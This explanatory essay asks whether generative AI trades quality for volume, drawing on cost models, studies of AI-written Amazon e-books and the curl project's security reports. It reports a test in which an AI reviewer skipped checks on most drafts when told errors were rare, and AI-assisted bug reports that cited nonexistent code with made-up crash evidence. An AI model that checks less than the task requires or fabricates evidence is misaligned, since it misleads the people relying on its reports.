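# Quantity and quality in AI-generated work: whether expertise still matters and how to measure the difference

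## The argument: output became cheap and checking did not

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material from a written request. It can produce in minutes a draft report or working program that used to take a day or a week. Checking whether the result is good is slower, and usually takes someone who knows the subject away from their own work. Critics therefore argue that AI shifts effort from quality to volume and fills shops, inboxes and journals with AI slop, meaning low-quality material that people produce in bulk with little effort.

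*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic version of the argument. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying it can fall only so far because verification depends on human time and experience. The paper argues that past some point a firm can profit from using output that nobody has checked, even though other people bear part of the damage. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (Tate and Yang, 2026) makes much the same argument about offices.

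A popular form of the argument, Wilkins's *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (2026), goes further and concludes that AI is more trouble than it is worth. It relies mainly on an essay by Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, which the Kansas Press Association carried as *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026). Feigh's own conclusion is milder. She grants that the studies establish no universal "tax" for verification, and reads them as showing only that the speed of producing a draft is an incomplete measure of productivity.

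### Claims that can fail separately

The argument combines three claims, about volume, quality and expertise, and any of them could be true without the others.

The claim about volume is that people make and submit more work once they have AI. Quantity means the number of finished items, such as books or papers, that reach a reviewer, buyer or reader in a given period. Words and lines of code are poor measures because a tool that pads every document would raise them without adding any items. The claim fails if the number of items stays on its pre-AI trend, or if it rises just as fast where hardly anyone uses AI.

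Quality means how well an item does the job its user needs it to do. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) usefully defines a defect as whatever the task's owner would send back. Where reviewers make decisions, a rough measure of quality is the acceptance rate, the share of submitted items that a responsible reviewer accepts as good enough to use.

"Quality is falling" can mean that the average item is worse, that the best items are worse, or that there is less good work in total. A steady acceptance rate is evidence against a fall in the average, provided reviewers have kept their standards. If this year's top hundred items are as good as those of 2021, that is evidence against a fall at the top. The total has not fallen if more good items reach their users, even after accounting for the hours spent finding them. Selection effects can also distort the comparison. If weaker writers were the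 keenest to take up AI, their AI-assisted work would look worse than other people's for reasons unrelated to AI.

Domain expertise is knowledge and practice in the field the work belongs to, as distinct from skill at using AI. AI may make it matter less, because the tool supplies what a novice lacks, or more, because somebody has to tell good output from bad. The relevant measure is the gap between experts and novices on the same task with the same tool. Expertise matters no less than before if that gap is as wide with AI as without it, and no more than before if novices with AI do as well as experts with AI, at least for that task.

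### Making, directing and judging

Expertise includes making work, directing it and judging it, and part of the disagreement about expertise comes from treating these as one thing. For example, an accountant can make a memo on whether a client owes a certain tax because she knows the rules and can write them up. When she uses AI, she also directs the work, because she knows which facts the answer depends on and puts them in the request. She then judges the result, for instance by noticing that a rule in the draft does not apply to this kind of company. AI most directly takes over the making. Catalini and his coauthors expect firms to settle into a "sandwich" in which humans set the intent, machines execute, and humans verify the outcome and answer for it, which would leave directing and judging with people.

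Judging work is hard without knowledge of the field. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* notes that a user may not know what a sound answer would look like, and may also fail to recognise or diagnose a failure after it has happened. Even people who are good at making the work may be poor at checking it. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced far better than what they had only read, and research in which easily readable text seemed more credible. It is also harder to know when to stop checking than when to stop writing, because a writer generally knows when a draft is done but a checker can't tell whether an error remains.

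So people skip checking AI output. In Lockey and Gillespie's global survey, reported in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (2025), 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. Whoever receives the work then has to check it. Tate and Yang worry that if expert reviewers tire of this and resign, more junior replacements may trust the output and sign it off faster.

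### What the maker pays and what the reviewer pays

A small model shows why the split between maker and reviewer matters. Suppose an item has a chance *p* of being good. A good item is worth *v* and a bad one nothing. The maker spends *c* to make it, and somebody else spends *r* to review it, with *v*, *c* and *r* all in hours of skilled work. If the maker collects the value of a good item, submitting pays when

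*p·v* > *c*,

but the item is worth having, once everybody's hours count, only when

*p·v* > *c* + *r*.

Suppose a good item is worth *v* = 30 hours and any item takes *r* = 1 hour to review. If an item takes *c* = 10 hours to make, it is worth the maker's time when its chance of being good, *p*, is above 1/3. It is worth the maker's and reviewer's combined time when *p* is above 11/30, or about 0.37. These thresholds are close, so a maker who is careful with their own time is also roughly careful with the reviewer's. If AI cuts *c* to half an hour, the maker's threshold falls to 1/60, but the combined threshold falls only to 1/20. Items between these two thresholds benefit the maker but take more combined time than they are worth. For example, an item with a 1-in-30 chance of being good has an expected value of one hour. It takes the maker half an hour and the reviewer an hour, so the maker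 gains half an hour while the two together lose half an hour.

The width of the band between the bars is still *r*/*v*, here 1/30, because it doesn't depend on *c*. But the band now sits lower, and people can fill it faster. At ten hours an item, a maker's forty-hour week produces four submissions, which take four hours to review. At half an hour an item, it produces eighty submissions and eighty hours of reviewing, so every full-time maker needs two full-time reviewers. Most items in the lower band are also bad. At *p* = 1/60, a reviewer spends an average of sixty hours to find one item worth thirty hours.

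Some invented numbers show how average and total quality can part company. Values and costs are in hours, with *v* and *r* as before.

| | Items | Good items | Acceptance rate | Value | Making | Review | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1,500 | 1,000 | 100 | +400 |
| AI, moderate growth | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 2,400 | 500 | 1,000 | +900 |
| AI, flood | 2,500 | 110 | 4.4% | 3,300 | 1,250 | 2,500 | −450 |

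If output grows moderately, the average item is much worse than before AI, but people as a whole are better off. If output grows far more than that, people as a whole are worse off, even though there are more good items than ever. The acceptance rate falls in both cases, so a fall doesn't show whether people are better or worse off.

The table also assumes that reviewers have enough hours to check everything. If they have only 500 and take items in no particular order, they review a fifth of the items and accept about 22 good ones, compared with 50 before AI. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of knowledge discovery through AI, likewise concludes that the capacity to verify sets the pace of discovery once verifying takes far more resources than generating. More than one person may also have to spend *r*. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points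 out that an author structures an argument once, but each reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. With three readers at an hour each, the bar in the example rises from 1/20 to about 1/9.

The model assumes that makers know *p*, which is generous to them. A novice who cannot judge the output may mistake a 1-in-100 item for a 1-in-10 one and submit it in good faith.

Real values for *c* and *r* are scarce, but one set of tasks has both. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues for OpenAI (2025), collects tasks from the actual work of professionals in 44 occupations. Lijo reports that on the public subset, an expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an attempt at it (using graders' time as a stand-in for review), while GPT-5, a 2025 model, took about four and a half minutes to produce a draft. Reviewing therefore went from taking about a quarter as long as doing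 the task to taking about 24 times as long as producing a draft with the model.

An expert who reviews every draft can go at most about 3.6 times faster than one who works alone, even if every draft is perfect. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's 39% of the time. If only that share of drafts passes and the expert redoes the rest from scratch, the speedup is 1.12 times. Better models can bring the speedup closer to the 3.6 limit, but only faster reviewing can raise the limit much.

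### If checking gets cheaper too

None of this holds if *r* falls along with *c*. If the review in the example takes six minutes instead of an hour, the item is worth having above 1/50, and the harmful band shrinks to between 1/60 and 1/50. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) gets a related result from a formal model of journals, in which making papers easier to produce can reduce verified knowledge and better verification technology counteracts this effect.

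Automated checking can cost far more than automated writing and still cost little relative to the value of the work. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), the cheapest models wrote a misinformation article for about 0.1 cents, while having an AI agent fact-check it cost more than 20 cents, over 100 times as much. But the width of the band depends on *r* relative to *v*, not on *c*, and twenty cents is negligible beside an item worth thirty hours of skilled work. If a check at that price were reliable, it would more or less solve the problem.

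The reliability of automated checking is harder to establish. The automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues trained in 2025 agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 71%. Although these figures are close, the team did not consider the grader a full substitute for experts. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work.

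An AI checker may also check too little. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of forty drafts of a financial brief and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review them. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the model looked up nothing for 29 of the 40 drafts, and nine briefs went out with errors. It fixed the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so it failed because it checked too little, not because it lacked the ability. The test covered only one model and one kind of document.

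Lijo also has a theoretical reason to care more about *r* than about better drafts. Suppose a checker who knows the error rate keeps searching until another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute of later work. If finding a defect takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it adds 600 minutes of work later, the checker stops when the chance of a remaining defect falls to 5/(600 − 10), about 0.85%. That threshold is the same however often the drafts are wrong. A better AI therefore saves checking time but doesn't reduce the defects in the finished work until its own error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile. Halving the time it takes to find a defect, however, also halves the rate of missed defects. The exact result assumes an idealised search in which the chance of having missed a defect decays exponentially, and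 people who trust the tool too much will stop earlier and miss more.

### Why the early experiments pointed the other way

The first large studies of generative AI at work found little sign of a tradeoff between speed and quality. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang describe an experiment they ran in January and February 2023 with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. They gave each participant two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes and offered a randomly chosen half ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for the second task. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used AI. Access to ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40% and raised grades by 18%.

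The weaker writers gained most. Without ChatGPT, a person's grade on the first task predicted their grade on the second fairly well, with a correlation of 0.41. With ChatGPT, the correlation was 0.14. Grades converged because most users pasted in ChatGPT's text and changed little or nothing. Those who spent longer on the text after pasting it earned no better grades, and the users' average was no higher than that of raw ChatGPT output.

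*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found a similar pattern in customer support over a longer period. It followed 5,172 support agents as their firm introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies that agents could use or ignore. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. (The 2023 draft's widely repeated figures were 14% overall and 34% for novices.) The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant gain and had slightly lower resolution rates and customer satisfaction. Agents with the tool and two months on the job did as well as agents without it who had more than six months.

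Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this to the assistant's training. Its developers trained it on past conversations and gave extra weight to those of top performers, so its suggestions passed on habits that the best agents already had and others could learn. Earlier office computing had mostly helped workers who were already skilled or educated. The new technology did the opposite in these two studies, so it was reasonable to expect that AI would narrow skill gaps generally.

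Later evidence partly supports this. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem in late 2025, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group without AI, and 0.139 higher with it. But the study compared people by education rather than domain expertise, and the researchers designed the task to require no domain expertise. They also list studies in which AI widened gaps, including one of Kenyan entrepreneurs in which AI advice helped the stronger businesses and hurt the weaker ones.

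The choice of task probably explains much of the optimism. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, found that over 70% of experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, and that the evidence on who gains from AI in complex tasks was mixed. Noy and Zhang's assignments fitted into a short prompt, so people needed no special knowledge to direct the tool. Nobody checked the facts in the answers, because that would have exceeded the budget for evaluators. The experiment measured people's ability to produce work, which is where one would expect AI to narrow differences in performance most.

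Noy and Zhang noted that checking AI output might or might not require expertise, and used programming as their example. If the person working with the tool has to be expert enough to proofread its code, expertise stays scarce and programmers' wages could rise. If basic knowledge is enough, far more people can do the job, and wages could fall even as productivity rises.

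## E-books on Amazon: three times as many releases

Self-publishing is a good place to test the claim about volume, because an author can sell even a draft that took little effort as an e-book on Amazon without an editor accepting it. Readers then judge the books by choosing which to buy and read. The economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) measured how the number of new e-books changed as generative AI spread, and how many readers the extra books found, in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. They first circulated the paper in January 2026 and revised it in May, and some of the results changed considerably.

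Amazon's search page shows roughly how many English-language e-books were released in each category and month. These counts total about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and more than 300,000 in late 2025. The rise began a little before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from NBER, the economics organisation that circulates the paper, reports at most 100,000 monthly releases in mid-2021 and about 120,000 by late 2022. If monthly releases had kept rising by about 20,000 each year, they would have reached around 180,000 by late 2025, so the claim about volume holds comfortably for e-books on Amazon.

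To find out how many of the new books contained AI text, Reimers and Waldfogel drew about 160 random titles per category and month, 331,360 in all, and weighted them to represent the ten million e-books released from 2020 to 2025. They ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the sampled titles through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. They counted a book as AI unless Pangram classified its preview as fully human. Nobody knows which models these books' writers used, but in an April 2025 survey the paper cites, 85% of authors who used AI used ChatGPT.

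| Year | New e-books | Share with AI | Books without AI | Books with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | near 0 | 1.29 million | near 0 |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million | 0.41 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million | 0.62 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million | 1.62 million |

(The shares are averages over each year. The monthly share passed 60% during 2025.)

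Books with AI make up about nine tenths of the growth between 2022 and 2025. AI may have caused less of the growth than that, since some of these authors would have written a book anyway. Travel had the highest AI share of the 30 categories and grew fastest, with 9.1 times as many releases in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022. Business and money had the third-highest AI share but grew only 1.6 times, so AI may mostly have changed how people wrote books in that category rather than how many they wrote.

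The increase is also largely confined to Amazon. US copyright registrations for text works rose from 152,000 in 2020 to 156,000 in 2024, and the number of new ISBNs, the identifiers that publishers buy for their books, fell between 2023 and 2024. Both series end before the steepest part of the rise on Amazon. Amazon is a large exception, with over two thirds of the world's e-book market, but its figures are not a guide to what traditional publishers release.

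### How many readers the AI books found

Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel mainly use the number of ratings a book has received as a proxy for sales. In sales estimates for 2017 to 2022, the correlation between the log number of ratings and log sales was nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after seven months. This makes the number of ratings usable for comparing large groups of books but unreliable for any single title.

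Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so the economists projected how many each book would have at six years old. They recorded every book's ratings in February and again in April 2026 and used the change to work out how fast ratings accumulate at each age. A book from December 2025 had only four months of actual ratings, so most of its score is projected. The growth rates beyond about age three can only come from books released before AI writing became common. If ratings for AI books slow down sooner than they did for those earlier books, the projection overstates how many the AI books will collect.

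AI books had 61% fewer projected ratings than other books from the same category and month. Among books with recent sales, the AI books' sales ranks were about 35% worse, and their average star rating was 0.2 lower. The raw averages, about 6 ratings for an AI book and 82 for a human one, make the gap look much bigger, but the human group includes books from 2020 to 2022, which have had years to collect ratings.

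### Weaker authors took up AI first

The gap could mean that AI makes books worse, or that the people who use it wrote less popular books to begin with. To separate these explanations, Reimers and Waldfogel collected every e-book released since 2008 in eight small subcategories, such as women sleuths and sports biography, and checked 9,120 recent ones for AI.

Authors who first published after 2022 used AI in more than 40% of their books, compared with about 10% for authors who were already active and even less for those whose earlier books had been popular. The table shows how many fewer ratings AI books received than non-AI books, first across all authors and then among books by the same author.

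| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across all authors | 89% | 84% | 78% |
| Same author | 35% | 30% | 29% |

So 35 to 40% of the gap remains between books by the same author, and the rest is a selection effect. AI may not cause all of that remaining gap. An author might use AI for a quick side project and write the book they care about by hand, and the two books would have performed differently even without AI.

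Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the narrowing of the same-author gap to better technology, but the evidence for this is weak. In logs, that gap fell from 0.438 in 2023 to 0.341 in 2025, with standard errors of 0.19 and 0.13, so the change could easily be noise. When they account for how many AI books the author had already released, it falls only from 0.425 to 0.395. The gap across all authors shrank by much more over the same period, 0.69, so most of that narrowing seems to come from a change in who uses AI, with more of the stronger authors starting to use it.

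An author's record before AI predicts a book's readership better than whether the book contains AI-generated material. This is some evidence that the person still matters, but it doesn't clearly show that expertise does, because popular authors have both skill and a name that readers look for, and the data can't separate the two effects.

### Why the average can fall while good books increase

Suppose 1,000 books come out each month, and their quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. AI then adds 2,000 books with the same spread but a mean of −1. The average quality of all 3,000 books falls to (0 × 1,000 − 1 × 2,000)/3,000, or about −0.67.

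The 100th-best of the original books has a quality of about 1.28. An added book has to be at least 2.28 standard deviations above the added books' mean to match that. About 1.1% of them are, or 23 books, so 123 books are now at least that good instead of 100. The 10th-best original book has a quality of 2.33, and an added book has to be at least 3.33 standard deviations above the added books' mean to match it. Fewer than one in 2,000 are, so about 11 books are now at least that good instead of 10.

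| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0 | −0.67 |
| Quality needed to be in the top 10% | 1.28 | 0.76 |
| Quality of the 100th-best book | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| Books above the old 100th-best mark | 100 | 123 |
| Books above the old 10th-best mark | 10 | 11 |

Readers who pick at random, whether from all the books or from the top tenth, are worse off. Readers who work down from the top of a ranked list are slightly better off. The added books are two thirds of the total but only 18% of those above the 100th-best mark and 8% of those above the 10th-best, so the benefit shrinks towards the top.

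The result depends heavily on how much the added books vary in quality, because uniformly mediocre books add nothing at the top however many there are. If the added books had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, one of them would need to be more than 4.5 standard deviations above their mean to match the old 100th-best book, and in practice none would.

The Amazon data resemble the first case more than the second. After 2022, the average release and books at any given percentile drew fewer ratings, but books at a given rank drew more. The January version of Reimers and Waldfogel's paper, which did not yet use AI detection, reported that the top 1,000 releases per category and month had improved but the top 100 had not. In the May version, growth in releases made no detectable difference to the 200 most-read books in a category and month, and the improvement started below them. The top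 may have improved slightly, since a gain as small as the one in the example, from 10 books to 11, would be hard to detect, but there is no sign that it got worse.

### What readers gained

Economists call the value that buyers get from a product, beyond what they pay for it, consumer surplus. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate it with a standard model of how people choose among products. In the model's simplest form the surplus is proportional to

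ln(1 + Σ *e*^δ),

where δ is a book's appeal, inferred from how many people read it, and the sum runs over all the books on offer. A book that hardly anyone wants has a very low δ and adds almost nothing. Their preferred version also includes a number for how readily readers swap one book for another.

They then compare each year's releases with and without the AI books. AI books raised the surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 figure could range from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. AI books more than doubled the number of titles that year, so a 7.2% gain means the typical AI book was worth very little to readers.

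In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise the surplus by a quarter to a half. That estimate was for a future steady state, so it isn't strictly comparable with the later single-year figure, which is much smaller. They have since revised the paper again and retitled it *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*. In the new abstract, they write that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly" and give no percentage.

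Even the modest gain depends on two generous assumptions. The model assumes that readers already know every book's appeal, so it leaves out the hours they spend on samples and bad purchases. This is equivalent to setting *r* to zero in the earlier model of makers and reviewers. It also assumes that human authors would have published the same books, with the same appeal, if the AI books had never appeared.

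### What other books lost

The second assumption would fail if competition from AI books led other authors to write less, which depends partly on how much income they lose. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, points to a parallel study from July 2026 that reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about the effect on authors. Its researchers ran the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels (romance, fantasy, crime and so on) through Pangram. The novels were released between January 2023 and March 2026, and the researchers had daily Amazon sales for them.

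A fifth of the novels were more than 25% AI text. They made up 12% of sales and 11% of revenue in the 90 days after release, so here too the average AI book did worse than the rest. Some still did very well, and the most successful earned $643,000 in its first year.

In the study, the number of books selling in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. Part of that fall is probably an artifact of the data, which contain no books from before 2023. The first quarter therefore includes only new titles, while later quarters mix new titles with older ones whose sales have usually faded.

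The researchers also make a fairer comparison, using each book's revenue over the same period around its release. On this measure too, later books earned less, including those with no AI text. The fall was steepest in the genres with the most AI text, and the pattern reversed in fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI text appeared latest and least. A general market slump is therefore a less likely explanation. But the comparison between genres covers only eight groups, which differ in many other ways, and the researchers call it observational.

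Books with no AI text also held a smaller share of the top 25 places where AI was more common, about 88% in the genres and months with the least AI and about 63% in those with the most. This is weaker evidence of harm than the revenue figures, because each AI book that enters the top 25 displaces another book, even if that book sells as many copies as before.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Reimers and Waldfogel examine whether readers are better off and the July study examines whether authors are. An influx of cheap substitutes can help readers while hurting authors. The July study found AI in a fifth of books, while Reimers and Waldfogel found it in more than half of 2025's releases. Differences in coverage and method help explain the gap. The July study covered fiction, which was among the categories with less AI in Reimers and Waldfogel's data. It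 also left out books that hardly sold and set a higher bar for counting a book as AI.

They do disagree about what happened to human-written books. Reimers and Waldfogel find that these books kept about the same readership, and that authors who were active before AI released more books than before. According to the abstract of the latest version, those authors' output without AI held steady, so the increase came from books made with AI. Neither finding rules out a loss of income, because authors can publish as much as before and keep about the same number of readers but earn less if prices fall. The projected ratings are also less precise than daily sales, and they average over 30 categories, many of which may not have become as crowded as genre fiction. The sales data are therefore better evidence of what happened to income in genre fiction.

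If incomes do fall, authors may eventually write less, and readers would then lose some of what they gained. Illustrators have already cut back on Pixiv, a site where they share their work. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that people who drew characters from franchises such as Pokémon cut their uploads most where AI images had spread most. The book data show no such decline so far.

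### What the detector counts as AI

Both book studies depend on Pangram, which seems to make few mistakes on text that is entirely human or entirely AI-generated. It found almost no AI text in the 9,923 books from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of which came out before ChatGPT. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that a recent version, Pangram 4.1, raised no false alarms on fully human documents and caught about 97% of fully AI ones.

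Text that a person wrote and an AI then edited is harder to classify. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of human-written academic abstracts that an AI had only refined. If it flags edited books at a similar rate, the AI group contains an unknown number of novels and guides that people wrote and then polished with AI. Those probably do better than fully generated books, in which case the readership gap for the latter is wider than 61%.

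Researchers can reduce this problem by setting a stricter rule. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied applications to a master's programme using another detector, GPTZero. Its main results count only essays that GPTZero labelled "AI written" with high confidence, a rule that flagged almost no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. Reimers and Waldfogel count every book that Pangram doesn't label fully human. Pangram labelled only 5% of their books partly AI, about a sixth of those they count as AI, so leaving these out wouldn't change the totals much. It also wouldn't remove polished books that Pangram labelled wholly AI.

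The short preview can also cause the opposite error, because a book with a human opening and AI chapters later on passes as human. As a rough check on the total, Reimers and Waldfogel calculate that the AI share in 2025 would be 58% if all growth since 2022 came from AI. They detected 53%. The similar figures support the estimated scale, but they could also result from errors that cancel out, such as missed AI books and growth unrelated to AI.

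### Popular books and good books

Reimers and Waldfogel use "quality" to mean "whatever induces people to buy books", which includes the cover, the marketing, the author's name and the price. AI books cost about $8 on average, against $16.50 for the others. Replacing "Quality" with "Usage" in the title was therefore sensible. Usage doesn't measure what an expert would think of the prose. That takes blind grading, in which people judge the work without being told who or what made it.

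The July study's one measure of the writing itself is the share of each book made up of rare phrases of five or more words that also occur in a handful of earlier books. That share was 42% for bestselling novels with substantial AI text, 37% for self-published bestsellers with none, and 19% for fiction that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. By this measure, AI bestsellers are a little more derivative than their human competitors, but AI doesn't explain the larger gap between popular self-published fiction and prize fiction.

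Star ratings have problems of their own. Dibia collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026, and had a language model mark those that accused the book of being AI-written. The model marked 4.4% of all the reviews and 35% of those for books about generative AI. The book with the most accusations, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, still averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its most visible critical reviews called it AI-written. Accused books ranked no lower than the others, but the sample included only bestsellers, so any book that such reviews had pushed off the bestseller lists would be missing.

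Readers' accusations are also unreliable evidence of AI use. Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and Dibia thinks some reviewers now use "AI-generated" to complain about formulaic writing. Authors who never used AI can therefore lose readers' trust.

Popularity is a better measure of quality for novels than for factual books. A reader who enjoyed a romance got what they paid for, however it was written, but people usually buy a guide because they don't know the subject, so they may not notice its mistakes. One reviewer in Dibia's sample complained that a herb book had photographs of the wrong plants, but a buyer who couldn't recognise the plants might have given it five stars. In Reimers and Waldfogel's data, the AI share was highest in travel, computing, business and cookery, where many buyers don't know the subject.

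## Security reports to the curl project: from false reports to too many good ones

The people who maintain a widely used program can't safely skip a report of a security flaw the way readers can skip a book that doesn't interest them. curl is a free program that applications and devices use to transfer data over the internet. In *a CVE dispute* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has around thirty billion installed copies. As of October 2026, six people assess all its security reports, a volunteer role that Stenberg describes in *The 2026 curl team* (2026).

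Under curl's vulnerability disclosure policy, the team investigates each report and accepts or rejects it. In practice there are three outcomes:

- A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to harm people who run curl. The team grades it low, medium, high or critical, depending on how hard it is to trigger and how much damage it could do.
- An ordinary bug is a real mistake with no practical effect on security. Small memory leaks usually count as ordinary bugs, and so do many crashes.
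- A false report describes something that isn't a mistake. The documentation may already describe the behaviour, or the reporter (or their AI) may have made it up.

Confirming a vulnerability creates more work, because the team then has to fix it, write an advisory saying which versions it affects, and give it a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue that security teams around the world follow. Stenberg compiles the statistics himself, but outsiders can check them because the project's policy is to make every report public once the team has dealt with it.

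### Invented reports in 2025

curl began paying rewards for vulnerabilities in 2019 through HackerOne, a platform for security reports. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg counted 477 reports over the first five and a half years. Of these, 73 were vulnerabilities (15%), 92 were ordinary bugs (19%) and 311 were neither (65%), with one still open. So most reports were already worthless before AI slop became a serious problem. The team could live with that because it could usually dismiss a bad report in a few minutes.

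AI made bad reports look good. Stenberg's slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, include a report from this period that described a fault in a nonexistent function and gave made-up evidence of a crash. In May 2025, Stenberg wrote in a post, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, that curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI help. The project began to ban anyone who sent in slop.

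By early July 2025, about 20% of the year's reports were AI slop and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. With one report in twenty genuine, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours of skilled time for every vulnerability found. Some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl.

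The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, after spending over $100,000 on 87 vulnerabilities, and left HackerOne. Stenberg suspected the money was a large part of the problem. HackerOne's comparison supports this only partly, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid rewards and their report volumes stayed roughly flat or fell slightly. curl's worst figures are therefore not typical of open-source projects in 2025.

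### The reports got better and kept coming

Reports dropped off in February. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, without rewards, because GitHub, where it develops its code, lacked features the team needed for handling reports. Curl received few made-up reports after that. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15–16% identified vulnerabilities.

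The acceptance rate was therefore back to its level before AI. But the 2025 volume was already more than double that of earlier years, so both the number of reports to assess and the number of real vulnerabilities to fix were now over four times what they were before AI.

It's hard to say how much ending the rewards contributed to the improvement, since AI tools were getting better at the same time. Better tools are probably the main reason for the new volume of good reports. People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, and not all of those projects had changed their rewards when curl did. He calls this an unscientific poll, and people with the problem were more likely to answer. Ending the rewards may still have driven away some people who sent made-up reports.

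The volume kept rising into the autumn. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 16 October 2026 records that curl published 24 vulnerabilities with its October release, after a cycle of only six weeks. The average from 2019 to 2024 was about one a month. Later in October, about ten new reports arrived each day for several days, compared with three or four a week in September 2025. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by then the team had received hundreds of reports within a few months, and that AI had played some part in every one.

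### One batch, scored at 11% or 91%

In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for flaws, to find a high-severity vulnerability in curl. The project then signed up for regular scans. On 5 November it received an automated email listing 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. The email also included 23 ordinary bugs, which the team set aside for later. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic says which model the scanner uses.

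Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the team's verdicts on the 45:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The fix suggested in the completely wrong finding would have replaced correct code with code that had the reported vulnerability.

Of the 45 findings in the batch, 5 (11%) were good if "good" means a real vulnerability, and 41 (91%) were good if it means a real problem in the code. If a vulnerability must also have been reported with the right severity, the count falls to 4 (9%), because the team downgraded the one medium finding to low.

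The two main scores also give opposite answers about whether reports are improving:

| | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Any real problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 | 15% | 19% | 35% |
| 2026, before the scan | 15–16% | about 43% | about 59% |
| November scan | 11% | 80% | 91% |

(The middle row combines the April rate for vulnerabilities with a later average for bugs, so its total is approximate.)

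The scan was slightly worse than the reports people sent in before AI by the measure in the first column, but far better by the one in the last. The fall in the first column is weak evidence because the team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and accepting just two more of the 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities would have raised the rate to 7 out of 45, or 15.6%.

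The 91% figure probably overstates usefulness. Stenberg notes that users normally report a bug because it got in their way, whereas AI tools tend to find problems that no user has ever run into. Fixing one of these improves the code, but often by very little. The 11% figure understates usefulness because it leaves out the other 36 real mistakes.

The maintainers were also judging their own code, knew the findings came from an AI, and were short of time, so they had reasons to grade findings down. In June 2026 MITRE, the organisation that settles disputes over CVE numbers, sided with curl after a reporter appealed the project's decision to class a finding as an ordinary bug. That offers some reassurance about curl's grading, but it is a single case and concerned a different report.

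### Why better reports take longer to review

A maintainer can reject an invented flaw as soon as they see that the code it describes doesn't exist. But if the code exists and misbehaves, they have to work out whether an attacker could exploit it, under what conditions, and whether anyone runs curl that way. According to Stenberg's October slides, this takes hours to days per report, and better reports take longer. Fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick.

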